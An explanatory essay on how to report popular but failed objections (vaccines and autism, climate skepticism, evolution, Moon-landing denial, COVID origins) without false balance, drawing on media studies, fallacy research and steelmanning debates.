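# How to Acknowledge Popular but Failed Objections Without Creating False Balance

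## What false balance is, and the opposite mistake

False balance means presenting two positions as more evenly supported by the evidence than they are. The term comes from criticism of journalism. A reporter who quotes one person on each side of an argument can leave readers thinking that experts are evenly split when nearly all of them agree. Anyone explaining a well-supported claim that many people reject runs the same risk, whether a doctor talking to a parent or an AI system answering a question. Trying too hard to avoid false balance leads to the opposite mistake of leaving the objection out or denying that anyone makes it.

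Take the question whether childhood vaccines cause autism, and three short answers to it:

- "Many parents believe that vaccines caused their children's autism, and some doctors agree with them. Health agencies disagree. Parents should look at both sides and decide."
- "No. There is no dispute about this."
- "No. Many parents suspect a link, and a 1998 paper set off much of the worry, but large studies have found autism no more common among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated ones."

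The answer that tells parents to decide for themselves contains no false statement of fact, but it misleads because it leaves out which camp has the evidence. The flat denial gives the right verdict but falsely implies that there is no dispute. The public dispute is large, and a parent who has heard about it from a neighbour may conclude that the writer is ignorant or hiding something. Only the last answer reports the objection and gives a verdict on it with a reason.

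### Terms

An objection is a reason someone offers for doubting or rejecting a claim. A serious objection should noticeably lower an informed person's confidence in the claim. A failed objection, on examination, gives little or no reason to doubt it. A popular objection is one that many people voice, and it can also be a failed one, as the autism objection is. Expert consensus is agreement among nearly all those who study a question professionally. A weight-of-evidence statement is a sentence that tells the reader which view most of the evidence and expert opinion supports, such as "nearly all climate scientists accept that human activity is warming the planet."

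A writer can mention a failed objection without creating false balance. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) attribute the problem to how much weight journalists give an unscientific view, and they want people to remain able to voice such views in public discussion.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss every objection, including those that turn out to be serious. In *Sticking with the truth* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2013), a history of how the press covered the false claim that vaccines cause autism, Curtis Brainard describes a Finnish researcher who suspected that the flu vaccine Pandemrix had caused an outbreak of narcolepsy among European children. Colleagues ridiculed the researcher for months before other studies confirmed the link. Some scientists told Reuters that the autism scare had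 made them slower to credit reports of side effects. Brainard suspects that it had the same effect on journalists, since very few British or American reporters covered Pandemrix at all.

### Why reporters balance

Journalists have sensible reasons for practicing balance. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) takes its definition from the media scholar Robert Entman, under which reporters should present the legitimate spokespersons of each side in any significant dispute and give the sides roughly equal attention. Reporters do this partly to be fair and partly to protect themselves, since they can answer a charge of partisanship by pointing to quotes from both sides. Boykoff and Boykoff also cite Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, who argue that balance often serves as "a surrogate for validity checks" because the typical journalist, even one trained in science writing, has neither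 the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim. Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, later added that science journalists feel unable to tell an audience that one claim is surviving scrutiny better than its rival, even when the difference is large.

The norm of balance works tolerably well for many political disputes. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whose claim Boykoff and Boykoff set out to test, called it a fundamental check on bias when the issue is political or social. He objected to applying it to questions of science, where it seems to require reporters to treat competing views as having equal scientific weight.

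Suppose 100 specialists split 50 to 50 on a question, and a reporter seeking balance quotes one from each side. Now suppose they split 97 to 3, roughly the division among climate scientists on human-caused warming that Koehler (2016) gives in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* The reporter again quotes one from each side. Readers can't tell from either story how the specialists split, and in experiments, readers of such material tend to see less agreement than there is. According to Schmid and colleagues, balancing reduces bias only if the two positions have equal evidence behind them. Reporters need to know whether this is true before choosing the format, but those who balance because they lack expertise don't know.

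Campaigners have long understood this. Grimes, in *A dangerous balancing act* (2019), describes how science and health writers at first gave little attention to the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, because the evidence was weak. Anti-vaccine activists then took the story to non-specialist writers as a human-interest piece and urged them to report "both sides". Journalists from outside science came to write more than 80% of the British MMR stories. On climate, Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan that leaked in 1998 from an informal group of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations. It proposed a $600,000 media budget, with success measured by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

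### Counting it

Critics had complained about balance for years before Boykoff and Boykoff tried to measure it. They searched the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* for news stories published between 1988 and 2002 that contained the phrase "global warming". Excluding opinion columns, letters and book reviews left 3,543 articles, from which they sampled 636. They sorted these by how each handled the question of whether humans were contributing to the warming. In a pilot test, the two coded articles separately and agreed 93% of the time.

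Of the 636 articles, 340 bore on that question. They divided as follows:

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.65% |
| Both views, with emphasis on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Both views, with emphasis on doubt about it | 6.18% |
| Only the view that humans contribute | 5.88% |

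The headline figure comes to about 179 articles, a little over a quarter of the 636 in the sample, though people often repeat it as if it covered them all. Boykoff and Boykoff judged that the coverage closest to the state of the science mentioned both views and stressed the human contribution, rather than leaving the doubters out.

The "balanced" articles look harmless one at a time. A 1992 *Los Angeles Times* story reported that some scientists thought carbon dioxide was overheating the planet, then added that skeptics saw no evidence of warming beyond natural variation. A 1995 *Washington Post* story included a prediction by Piers Corbyn, of a London forecasting firm, that by 2000 people would regard the greenhouse theory as the scientific gaffe of the century.

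In 1988 and 1989, most stories stressed the human contribution. Balanced accounts became common in 1990, and from then through 2002 coverage differed from the scientific consensus by a statistically significant margin every year. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the shift to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of skeptics who had begun to appear regularly in the news.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. Boykoff and Boykoff took their standard from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, and applied it across all fifteen years, although they acknowledge that the panel's confidence grew during that time. An evenly divided story in 1991 was therefore a smaller error than the same story in 2001. They also counted stories about what to do, and found that 78.20% of 367 relevant articles were balanced between cautious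 or voluntary measures and urgent or mandatory ones. In *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, a critic accepted that they had found significant problems in how journalists described the science, but objected that they had confused what the science says with what ought to be done about it. The objection is a good one, because whether a government should prefer mandatory limits to voluntary ones depends on costs and values as well as physics. A reporter who gives several answers to that question isn't misreporting a scientific finding, so the 78.20% isn't evidence of false balance in the way the 52.65% is.

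Christopher Clarke of Cornell University made a similar count in *Questions of Accuracy and Balance* (2008), using articles on autism and vaccines in elite British and American newspapers from 1998 to 2006. According to CJR, 60% of the British articles and 49% of the American ones were "balanced". But Clarke counted articles as balanced if they mentioned both views or neither, so the figures overstate how often reporters set the two sides against each other. In the remaining articles, which gave only one view, British journalists tended to support the claim of a link, while American journalists tended to deny it. About 41% of the American stories made some attempt to rebut the link.

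So British readers could encounter something worse than false balance. spiked's *Anti-MMR mania* (2008) discusses a study of the MMR coverage by Boyce, who distinguished the two faults. She used "over-balancing" for coverage that made the evidence look equal when it wasn't, and "under-balancing" for the work of partisan journalists who reported only one side. In her view, an objective account could not have been balanced, because the evidence favoured one side.

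These counts are old, so they show roughly how common the habit was in leading newspapers, but not how common it is now. Koehler wrote in 2016 that many television and print reports still included comments from people who deny human-caused warming, but including a comment is much less than giving it equal space. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, says the media presented the US president's September 2025 warning of a link between the painkiller and autism as equally valid to scientists' rebuttals. This is a judgement about the coverage and isn't based on a count of articles.

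### Dunwoody's proposal and the BBC review

If reporters balance because they cannot judge the science, telling them to judge it better won't help much. Dunwoody proposed an easier job for them in *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (Nieman Reports, 2005). Reporters should find out where the bulk of the evidence and expert thought lies and tell the audience, but they need not determine what is true. They would still describe each view accurately and tell audiences that more than one exists, but they would add which view most experts hold at the time.

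This method is attractive because it requires only ordinary reporting skills. A reporter can phone twenty climatologists and ask what their field thinks, but would need years of training to check a climate model. The reporter must still decide who counts as an expert. Where experts really are divided, the method will correctly produce a story about that division. Koehler quotes a similar rule from the 2012 ethics handbook of National Public Radio, the American broadcaster, under which its journalists acknowledge when the balance of evidence weighs heavily on one side.

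In 2010 the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body, commissioned an assessment of the BBC's science coverage from Steve Jones, an emeritus professor of genetics at University College London, with a research group at Imperial College London, according to Science Media Centre NZ's *Review challenges BBC on science coverage*. His findings appeared in the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011). Jones praised the coverage in general but was most critical of how it handled climate change. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC’s coverage* reports that he called this a "microcosm of false balance" because some BBC reports gave the impression of two equally valid views on whether climate change was happening, when the evidence that it was happening was overwhelming. He proposed "due weight" as the standard instead of equal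 weight, and the Science Media Centre in London noted that the Trust agreed with him about false balance.

Despite the agreement at the top, Jones told a London debate in March 2014 that BBC News had failed to act on his findings and was still making the same mistakes, as Ponsford (2014) reported in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’ says prof*. Jones was hardly a neutral judge of this, but that July the BBC Trust's *Trust Conclusions on the Executive Report on Science Impartiality Review Actions* (2014) still described the work as "ongoing". The passage in North Coast Voices' *Excerpt from BBC Trust Conclusions on the Executive Report on Science Impartiality* (2014) repeats Jones's criticism that the impartiality guidelines were applied in an "over-rigid" way, and presents training and shared editorial judgement as the remedy. The Trust also told journalists to try to establish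 where the weight of scientific agreement lies and make it clear to audiences, which is close to Dunwoody's proposal.

### What a good report conveys

A weight-of-evidence statement describes how experts regard an objection but doesn't explain what is wrong with the objection. Readers who distrust the experts get little from hearing that they agree. A full report of a popular but failed objection therefore conveys four things.

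1. The objection exists. A reader who has already met it should be able to recognise it in the report.
2. Particular people voice it. "Skeptics contend" could mean half a profession or a handful of its members, and "many parents, and very few researchers" removes the doubt.
3. It fails. The verdict has to be about as hard to miss as the objection. In a 2011 series for the American programme *PBS NewsHour*, Robert MacNeil let his daughter make unfounded claims about vaccines and her son's autism, and told viewers that no scientific evidence supported them. Brainard calls that a throwaway line, and thinks that the broadcast sowed serious misunderstanding anyway.
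4. It fails for a reason that the reader can follow. Objections change shape: by 2013, Brainard writes, people who had blamed the MMR vaccine or a mercury-based preservative were blaming the number of shots and their timing. A reader who knows only that experts rejected the earlier version has no way to tell whether the new one deserves a fresh hearing.

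## Finding the popular version and the strongest version of an objection

Many popular objections come in several versions, and a good answer to one can fail to address another. People who reject evolution often ask why there are still monkeys if humans evolved from them. The biochemist Michael Behe objects to the standard account of evolution because he thinks certain parts of the cell could not have evolved by natural selection. Anyone reporting "the objection to evolution" has to decide which version to present and what refuting it would prove.

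### Writing down what people say

The popular version should come from people who hold it, in words they would use. According to Milius in *Accept it*, Eugenie Scott, who directed an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution in public schools, said the monkeys question was probably the second most common one she got on talk radio. *Monkeys and Uncles* (Black, 2010) describes a late-1990s clip in which Christine O'Donnell, later a candidate for Congress, put a slightly different version to a television audience.

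A question isn't yet an objection, so the writer has to supply the argument behind it:

1. If humans had evolved from monkeys, there would be no monkeys left.
2. There are monkeys.
3. So humans did not evolve from monkeys.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody doubts that there are monkeys, so the argument depends on its first premise, which people who ask the question seldom state. Evolving Thoughts' *Why are there still monkeys* traces that premise to the belief that a type of animal should go extinct once something else has evolved from it. An answer that never mentions this belief probably won't correct it.

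Some people who ask why there are still monkeys aren't objecting to evolution. Genetic Literacy Project's *Why are there still monkeys if evolution is real?* (2016), by a teacher of evolution, says the question comes both from creationists hoping to confound a professor and from people who don't know much about the subject. Both groups use the same wording, so the writer shouldn't assume hostility.

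One way to check the written version is the Ideological Turing Test, which *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* credits to Bryan Caplan. A person passes by presenting an opponent's view as persuasively as the opponent could. A short answer can meet a lower standard, which is that someone who holds the objection should recognize the summary as what they think. Their agreement doesn't prove that the summary is accurate, though. Stevens (2021) argues in *Fooling the Victim* that people can fall for a straw man of their own argument, so it helps to compare the summary with what people said before anyone offered them a wording.

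### Straw, weak and hollow men

A writer commits the straw man fallacy by distorting what an opponent said and then refuting the distortion. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) gives the example of a philosopher who proposes amending an expensive and stressful system of job interviews. A colleague replies that abandoning the system completely would be a mistake, though nobody had suggested doing so.

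The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin described another form of the fallacy, now usually called the weak man, in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006). The critic picks a poor argument that an opponent really made, refutes it, and treats the whole position as beaten. Suppose supporters of local food give several independent reasons for buying it. A critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and declares the movement ludicrous without addressing the other reasons.

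Aikin's later work with John Casey adds the hollow man, an opponent who doesn't exist. The critic invents a silly view, attributes it to unspecified people and refutes it. Aikin and Casey think the phrase "some say" is often a sign of this, because it hides that the writer has nobody in mind.

All three mistakes are easy to make about evolution. Writing that Behe denies that species share ancestors would be a straw man, since he accepts that they do. Answering the monkeys question and then claiming that critics of evolution have no better arguments would be a weak man. Writing "some say that no animal has ever changed in any way" would be a hollow man if the writer couldn't name anyone who says so.

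The weak man is the greatest danger in writing about popular but failed objections, because these objections are poor and people really do make them. Aikin and Casey think people can sometimes answer a weak argument, but shouldn't use its weakness to end the discussion too early or make the other side look incompetent. They imagine a couple discussing arguments against gay marriage. One mentions a blogger who said that it would leave nothing to stop him marrying his box turtle. The couple laugh, but neither suggests that this is the best their opponents can do. Aikin and Casey add that weak arguments can be widely held and take up much of the discussion, so refuting them can be useful. A writer may therefore answer the monkeys question, provided that the verdict applies only to that question.

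Readers have trouble noticing when a writer misrepresents an objection. In *Straw man*, Aikin and Casey (2017) point out that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct version. In their book *Straw Man Arguments* (2022), they stress that the onlooking audience is important to the fallacy's success. Someone arguing face to face can protest, but the readers of an article usually see only the writer's account of the other side.

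### The case for answering each version

The main reason to answer the popular version is that readers hold it. A radio caller who asks why there are still monkeys, and hears about the machinery of bacteria, hasn't had the question answered. Answering it can also help people who accept evolution. Black notes that some of them share the misconception behind the question, and blames the familiar drawings that show evolution as a single line of ancestors leading to a modern descendant.

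Answering the strongest version matters because a position can survive the loss of its worst argument. Creation Moments, a creationist ministry, tells its audience that the monkeys question "is not a good argument for creation". It explains that evolutionary theory gives apes, monkeys and humans a common ancestor and doesn't imply that all apes should have become human, but it still says that human evolution isn't difficult to refute. A committed creationist could fully agree with a reply to the monkeys question and be no closer to accepting evolution.

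A writer with limited space can skip a weaker version of an objection if it is a clumsy statement of the same reasoning as the strongest version, because one answer covers both. If the two are separate arguments against the same claim, each needs its own answer.

### Steelmanning and its critics

A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can construct. The best place to start is with a published version by someone who believes it, because believers have had reason to repair its faults. If there isn't one, the writer can try the repair:

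1. Remove any premise that is false.
2. Look for something true that could support the conclusion in its place.
3. If nothing supports the full conclusion, see whether a narrower one survives.
4. Check that what is left would still count against the original claim.

The monkeys objection depends on the premise that ancestors must disappear. Without that premise, the survival of monkeys gives no reason to doubt that humans evolved. One could reasonably ask why some primate populations changed so much more than others, but that question about primate history isn't an objection to evolution. A stronger objection has to rest on something other than the survival of monkeys.

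The popular version should come first even if the writer plans to improve on it. A commenter on *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* asked how anyone could steelman an idea without first understanding it.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks that people steelman far too often. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), he accepts that steelmanning is useful for brainstorming but objects to it as a standard habit in arguments. Replacing a person's belief with a better one misreports what they believe, and the substitute may be a view nobody holds. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, who found that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that if people don't have a good argument, "it's falsehood to pretend they do."

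Yudkowsky's complaint matters here because an objection that a writer has silently improved will look better supported than it is, which can create false balance even if the objection gets no extra space. Aikin and Casey call the improper use of such improvements the iron man fallacy. In one of their examples, Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor in a television interview how his party could invoke Ronald Reagan while opposing all tax increases, given that Reagan had raised taxes during a recession. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised them. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts had outweighed his increases. That claim is much easier to defend than Cantor's, but it wasn't the point in dispute. By presenting it as Cantor's view, the blogger made Stahl look ignorant when she had her facts right.

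The principle of charity, the advice to interpret other people's arguments favourably, has the same problem. According to Bensinger, people use "charity" to mean both being friendly and having accurate beliefs about others, and these goals can conflict. One commenter on his post had heard of a debating website whose moderators took the principle to mean that humans are basically good, and so banned cynical arguments. Bensinger prefers "non-uncharitableness", meaning correcting one's own tendency to think too badly of opponents. For a writer summarising an objection, this means fixing slips in wording but keeping mistakes in reasoning.

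A commenter on Bensinger's post defended steelmanning, arguing that someone reading a philosophy paper cares more about whether a conclusion is correct than about what its author thinks. If the published argument is bad but a similar one is good, a critic should notice. The same commenter once argued about free will with a religious acquaintance for over an hour, only to learn that they had agreed on the main point all along and that the acquaintance had disliked only the phrasing. Trying a steelman earlier would have saved most of the hour. Bensinger replied that any good treatment of whether a claim is true should consider the important reasons on both sides, whether or not anyone has offered a weak argument to improve.

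That reply removes most of the disagreement, at least for written answers. Bensinger's warnings are mainly about conversation, where the aim is often to understand a particular person. An article on whether humans evolved needs the best arguments that they didn't, but it must not attribute those arguments to people who have never made them.

### Monkeys and mousetraps

The monkeys objection fails because evolution branches. One population can split into several that change in different ways, and the others don't have to disappear when one becomes something new. William Meikle and Eugenie Scott, whose 2010 paper Black describes, recommend using cousins to explain this. Cousins share grandparents but aren't each other's ancestors, and living monkeys are related to humans in a similar way, only far more distantly. The Conversation's *Listening to creationists can strengthen our understanding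 of evolution* puts the last common ancestor of humans and a monkey more than 25 million years ago. It compares the mistake to thinking that English evolved from present-day German.

The usual short reply, that humans didn't evolve from monkeys, is imprecise. Black points out that some of our ancestors were monkeys, although not of any species alive now. "We did not evolve from any living monkey" is accurate and just as short. People who accept evolution can make worse mistakes. Eldredge and Eldredge (2010) criticise Bill Maher, the host of O'Donnell's television appearance, for implying that monkeys are still evolving into humans, and consider his understanding hardly more sophisticated than hers.

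Behe's argument has nothing to do with any of this. He set it out in a 1996 book, *Darwin's Black Box*, and defended it in *Reply to My Critics* (2001). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some systems in the cell consist of several interacting parts and stop working if any one of them is missing. Behe calls such systems irreducibly complex. His everyday example is a mousetrap, and his best-known biological one is the flagellum, the whip-like propeller of some bacteria, which needs at least a paddle, a rotor and a motor.
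2. An earlier version that lacked one of the parts would not have worked.
3. Natural selection improves things that already work, so it could not have built such a system by small improvements to the same function.
4. Deliberate design is therefore a better explanation.

The problem is the claim that the earlier version "would not have worked". *Irreducible incoherence and Intelligent Design* separates two meanings of it. On the weak reading, the earlier version could not have done the system's present job. This is true of some systems, but they could still have evolved, because their parts may have been doing another job. On the strong reading, the earlier version could not have done anything useful. That would be a real obstacle to evolution, but to show this, Behe would have to rule out every other use that any part or precursor might have had, and he hasn't.

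A system that needs all its parts can arise in several known ways. In 1918, the geneticist Hermann Muller described how a part that is merely helpful when it first appears can become essential later, once other parts have changed to depend on it. A system can also lose a part that once supported it and then need every part that remains, like a stone arch after builders remove the scaffolding. Parts can also change function. The biologist Kenneth Miller gives the example of the mammalian middle ear, which contains bones that once belonged to the reptilian jaw. In 2003, Lenski and colleagues watched computer programs evolve a complex function in a simulation, then found that removing any one of many interacting instructions destroyed that function.

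Behe replied to some of this. After H. Allen Orr put Muller's point to him, he conceded that his definition was ambiguous and added the word "necessarily", so that it covered only systems whose way of working requires several parts. He also admitted that the definition concerned removing parts from a finished system, whereas evolution has to produce the system in the first place, and said he hoped to fix this in future work. The added word excludes Orr's case, but the parts of the remaining systems could still have had an earlier use. Behe later said that irreducible complexity "does not automatically rule out" indirect routes, so he can no longer infer design just from the fact that a system needs all its parts.

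Behe has also complained of straw men. When Miller and the philosopher Robert Pennock argued that precursors could have had other functions, he accused them of attacking their own definitions instead of his. *Irreducible incoherence and Intelligent Design* blames Behe for using the strong meaning to challenge evolution and the weak one when critics reply. A writer doesn't need to settle this quarrel. Quoting Behe's definition with its date, and showing what follows on each reading, leaves Behe little room to say that he meant the other one.

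Answering a strong version also takes more care with the evidence, because its defenders will check it. The biochemist Russell Doolittle tried to refute Behe's claims about blood clotting by citing a study of mice that lacked two of the genes involved. He said the mice were normal for all practical purposes. Behe looked up the study and found that, according to its abstract, these mice were indistinguishable from mice lacking only the gene for fibrinogen, the protein that forms clots, which bleed and cannot clot. Doolittle's mistake gave Behe a fair point against his critics, though it doesn't make Behe's argument correct.

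Each objection needs its own refutation. Pointing out that lineages branch doesn't answer Behe, who disputes "the mechanism of natural selection, not common descent", and the fact that jawbones became ear bones doesn't explain to the radio caller why monkeys are still here. Behe's argument also isn't the strong version of the monkeys objection. The two have different premises and conclusions, and share only a general opposition to what biologists say about evolution.

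### Which version to answer, and how to label it

The choice depends on who is reading and how much the writer wants to conclude.

| Situation | What to answer |
|---|---|
| The reader asks about the popular version or plainly holds it, and the verdict will cover only that version | The popular version |
| The readers know the subject and don't hold the popular version | The strongest version |
| The readers hold the popular version, and the verdict will cover the whole position | Both, separately |

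If the strongest case consists of several independent arguments, a verdict on the whole position has to address each one. Judging whether the arguments fail is a separate task from finding them.

An improved version isn't always worth including. Aikin and Casey give four signs that it is a mistake:

- The improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful.
- Dealing with it would take time that clearer and more important issues need.
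- Taking it seriously would encourage more bad arguments from the same person.
- It would make earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

Writers should label each version of an objection so that readers know whose argument it is. They should introduce a popular version with a phrase such as "people often ask". For a published argument, they should name the author and, if the argument has changed over time, give a date. If the writer built the strongest version, they should say so: "A better argument, though not one that people usually make, would be..."

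Suppose that someone asks an AI system whether there are any good scientific arguments against evolution. A short answer could read:

"People often ask why there are still monkeys if we evolved from them. Living monkeys are our distant cousins, and one branch of a family can change without the others dying out. The biochemist Michael Behe accepts that species share ancestors, but he argued in 1996 that natural selection could not build structures that stop working when they lose a part. That doesn't follow, because a part can start out merely helpful and become essential later, or start out doing a different job."

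If the person had asked only about monkeys, the answer could stop before Behe.

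## Judging whether the objection has failed

A writer should run some checks before using a word such as "debunked", because experts have sometimes dismissed popular objections that deserved a hearing. Stating an objection accurately, in both its popular and its strongest version, doesn't show whether it is any good. The belief that NASA faked the Moon landings is a useful example for these checks because people have given so many separate reasons for it.

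### Five checks

1. Is the premise true? Some people argue that the Van Allen belts, zones of radiation around the Earth, would have killed the astronauts. The crews crossed the belts within hours, and their dosimeters recorded doses far too small to make anyone ill.
2. Does the conclusion follow? The astronauts' photographs show a sky without stars, as objectors say. But a camera set for brightly lit ground can't record faint stars, so a real landing would have produced the same pictures.
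3. Has anyone tested the prediction? If nobody landed, there should be no equipment at the landing sites. In 2009 a NASA spacecraft photographed the sites from lunar orbit, and the equipment was there.
4. Would the point matter if granted? The American government badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, which gave it a motive to fake a landing. It had the same motive to land.
5. Have independent specialists answered it? Someone who suspects NASA has little reason to trust NASA's photographs. Geologists in many countries have also studied the rocks that the astronauts brought back.

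"Independent" means that the specialists did their own work and have no stake in the answer. Ten experts who all rely on the same review count as one check.

An objection can fail these checks in different ways, and one kind of shortfall isn't a failure at all.

| Result | What the checks found | Moon-landing example | Is the question open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The premise is false, or a test went against it | Deadly radiation | No |
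| Irrelevant | The point is true but doesn't bear on the claim | The motive to win | No |
| Outweighed | The point counts slightly against the claim, but far stronger evidence supports it | NASA probably erased its original Apollo 11 tapes | No |
| Untested | Nobody has made the observation that would decide it | Equipment at the sites, before 2009 | Possibly |

An objection can fail before anyone tests it directly. Before an orbiter photographed the Apollo landing sites in 2009, the Moon rocks were already good evidence that people had landed. Writers should be careful with the phrase "there is no evidence", because it can mean either that people looked and found nothing or that nobody has looked.

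### How much an objection should count

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable an observation is if a statement is true than if it is false. For an objection, the statement is "the claim is wrong". A ratio of 1 means the observation was equally likely either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Suppose an informed person is 95% confident in a claim, which is the same as odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. To take account of contrary evidence, divide the odds by its likelihood ratio:

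- With a ratio of 1.2, the odds fall to about 15.8 to 1, which leaves the person about 94% confident.
- With a ratio of 10, they fall to 1.9 to 1, which leaves about 66%.

For someone who is 95% confident in a claim, an objection with a ratio of 10 is serious because it noticeably lowers their confidence. One with a ratio of 1.2 isn't, although there is no exact line between the two. The evidence for a very well-supported claim can outweigh an objection that would be serious against a moderately well-supported one. Someone who is 99.9% confident has odds of 999 to 1, and an objection with a ratio of 10 still leaves them about 99% confident.

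Weak evidence can also add up. Ten pieces with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would lower 95% confidence to about 75%, provided they are separate and not ten versions of one point.

Nobody can measure most of these ratios exactly, but to make even a rough estimate, the writer has to ask how surprising the observation would be if the claim were true. The ratio also depends on how the observation was selected. Suppose a man says that his grandfather smoked all his life and died at 95. If 5% of smokers would live that long if smoking is harmful, and 15% if it isn't, then a smoker picked at random who reached 95 would give a ratio of 3. But the man chose his example because his grandfather lived so long. A country with millions of smokers will contain many like him whether or not smoking kills, so the ratio for the observation that such a smoker exists is close to 1.

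### Can the label silence people who are right?

Critics of calling coverage "false balance" worry about what happens when the experts are wrong. The label gives editors a reason to drop a view or report it only as an error, and editors usually rely on current expert opinion to decide which views to treat this way. If that opinion is mistaken, researchers may avoid the dismissed view to protect their reputations, and funders may refuse to pay for studies of it. The lack of evidence then looks like confirmation that the experts were right.

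Two disputes about COVID-19 give this complaint its force. In one, the dissenters were right about the science. In the other, nobody yet knows.

#### Airborne spread

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization stated as fact on Twitter that COVID-19 did not spread through the air. It thought the virus travelled mainly in droplets that soon fell to the ground, which would make distance and handwashing more important than ventilation. That July, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise the risk of airborne spread.

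On 23 December 2021, WHO changed its public page on coronavirus transmission. According to Advisory Board's *The coronavirus is airborne* (2022), the new text acknowledged that people could catch the virus by inhaling infectious particles "at short range". Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022) calls the original statement a mistake and says the slow correction sowed confusion. Greenhalgh and colleagues, in *How Covid-19 spreads*, argue that inaccurate accounts of transmission led to a flawed policy response with tragic consequences.

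Asking whether anyone had tested the prediction would have caught this error. People often caught the virus from someone close by, but both theories predict this, because airborne particles are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out. Such cases therefore did little to favor either theory. To tell the theories apart, researchers needed to know whether people also caught the virus from across a room, and whether ventilation made a difference. WHO announced in March 2020 that the virus was not airborne, although that possibility had not yet been tested.

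The check for independent specialists would also have helped. Some of the people who knew most about how particles move through air worked outside infection control, and their later letter showed that WHO had not answered them.

#### A laboratory origin

People who say that COVID-19 came from a laboratory can mean different things. Some think that scientists engineered the virus. Others think that a researcher accidentally caught a natural virus, either in a laboratory or while collecting samples from animals. Evidence against engineering does not count against the second possibility.

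Early scientific papers on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 mostly addressed whether it was engineered. Liu, Saif and colleagues (2020) limited their title, *No credible evidence supporting claims of the laboratory engineering of SARS-CoV-2*, to that question. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2", published by five virologists in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020, went further and rejected "any type of laboratory-based scenario" as implausible. According to the Disinformation Chronicle's *NIH Demands Answers From Nature Medicine Over Ghostwritten COVID Origins Paper*, which is hostile to the paper, the journal's editor then called for people to put "conspiracy theories" about the virus's origin to rest. It also reports that an ABC News headline told "Conspiracy Theorists" that the virus was "Not a Laboratory Construct". Readers could easily have taken that to rule out a laboratory accident too.

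This fails the second check, whether the conclusion follows. The virus's genome can provide evidence about engineering, but it can't show where the first infected person caught a natural virus. Even the claim about engineering had been disputed in print by November 2020. *The genetic structure of SARS-CoV-2 does not rule out a laboratory origin* (Segreto and Deigin, 2020) pointed out that some methods of altering a virus leave no trace. This is a fair reason not to treat a clean genome as proof that the virus wasn't engineered, but it isn't evidence that it was.

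*A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses* tests the laboratory hypothesis against the prediction that a virus grown in a laboratory would carry genetic signs of having grown there. It argues that a stored sample that nobody grew would be very unlikely to infect anyone. But a virus that a researcher caught while sampling wild animals would also lack those signs, so the test covers only infection with a virus grown in a laboratory. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an animal origin and an accidental release both "remain viable", as Offord reported in *COVID-19's Origins Need Further Investigation, Say Scientists*.

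The independence of the 2020 paper is still in dispute. Its writers showed drafts to Anthony Fauci and Francis Collins, who then led American agencies that fund medical research, and to Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. In November 2026 Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, asked the journal to investigate whether these three men had secretly helped to write it. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) defends the paper. According to the column, Fauci and Collins testified that they changed nothing, and critics have cited only one edit by Farrar, from "unlikely" to "improbable". But The Disinformation Chronicle cites a report in which House Democrats said Farrar had a leading role in the drafting. A journalist in 2020 could have avoided depending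 on this paper by asking virologists who had no part in it.

### Where the origin question stands

The hypothesis is neither debunked nor confirmed. WHO's scientific advisers divided it into separate claims in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025):

- An animal origin is the best supported by the available data, though they could not establish when, where or how the virus first infected people.
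- They could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory-related accident, because they lacked much of the information needed to assess it.
- They found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural mutation and recombination.

The missing information includes staff health records and biosafety documents from laboratories in Wuhan, which WHO had requested from China. According to WHO (2025), China has also not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences or more detailed information about the animals sold at Wuhan's markets. In February 2026, 23 of the 27 original advisers wrote in *COVID's origins: what we do and don't know* (*Nature*) that they still thought most peer-reviewed evidence favoured an animal origin and that nobody could be certain.

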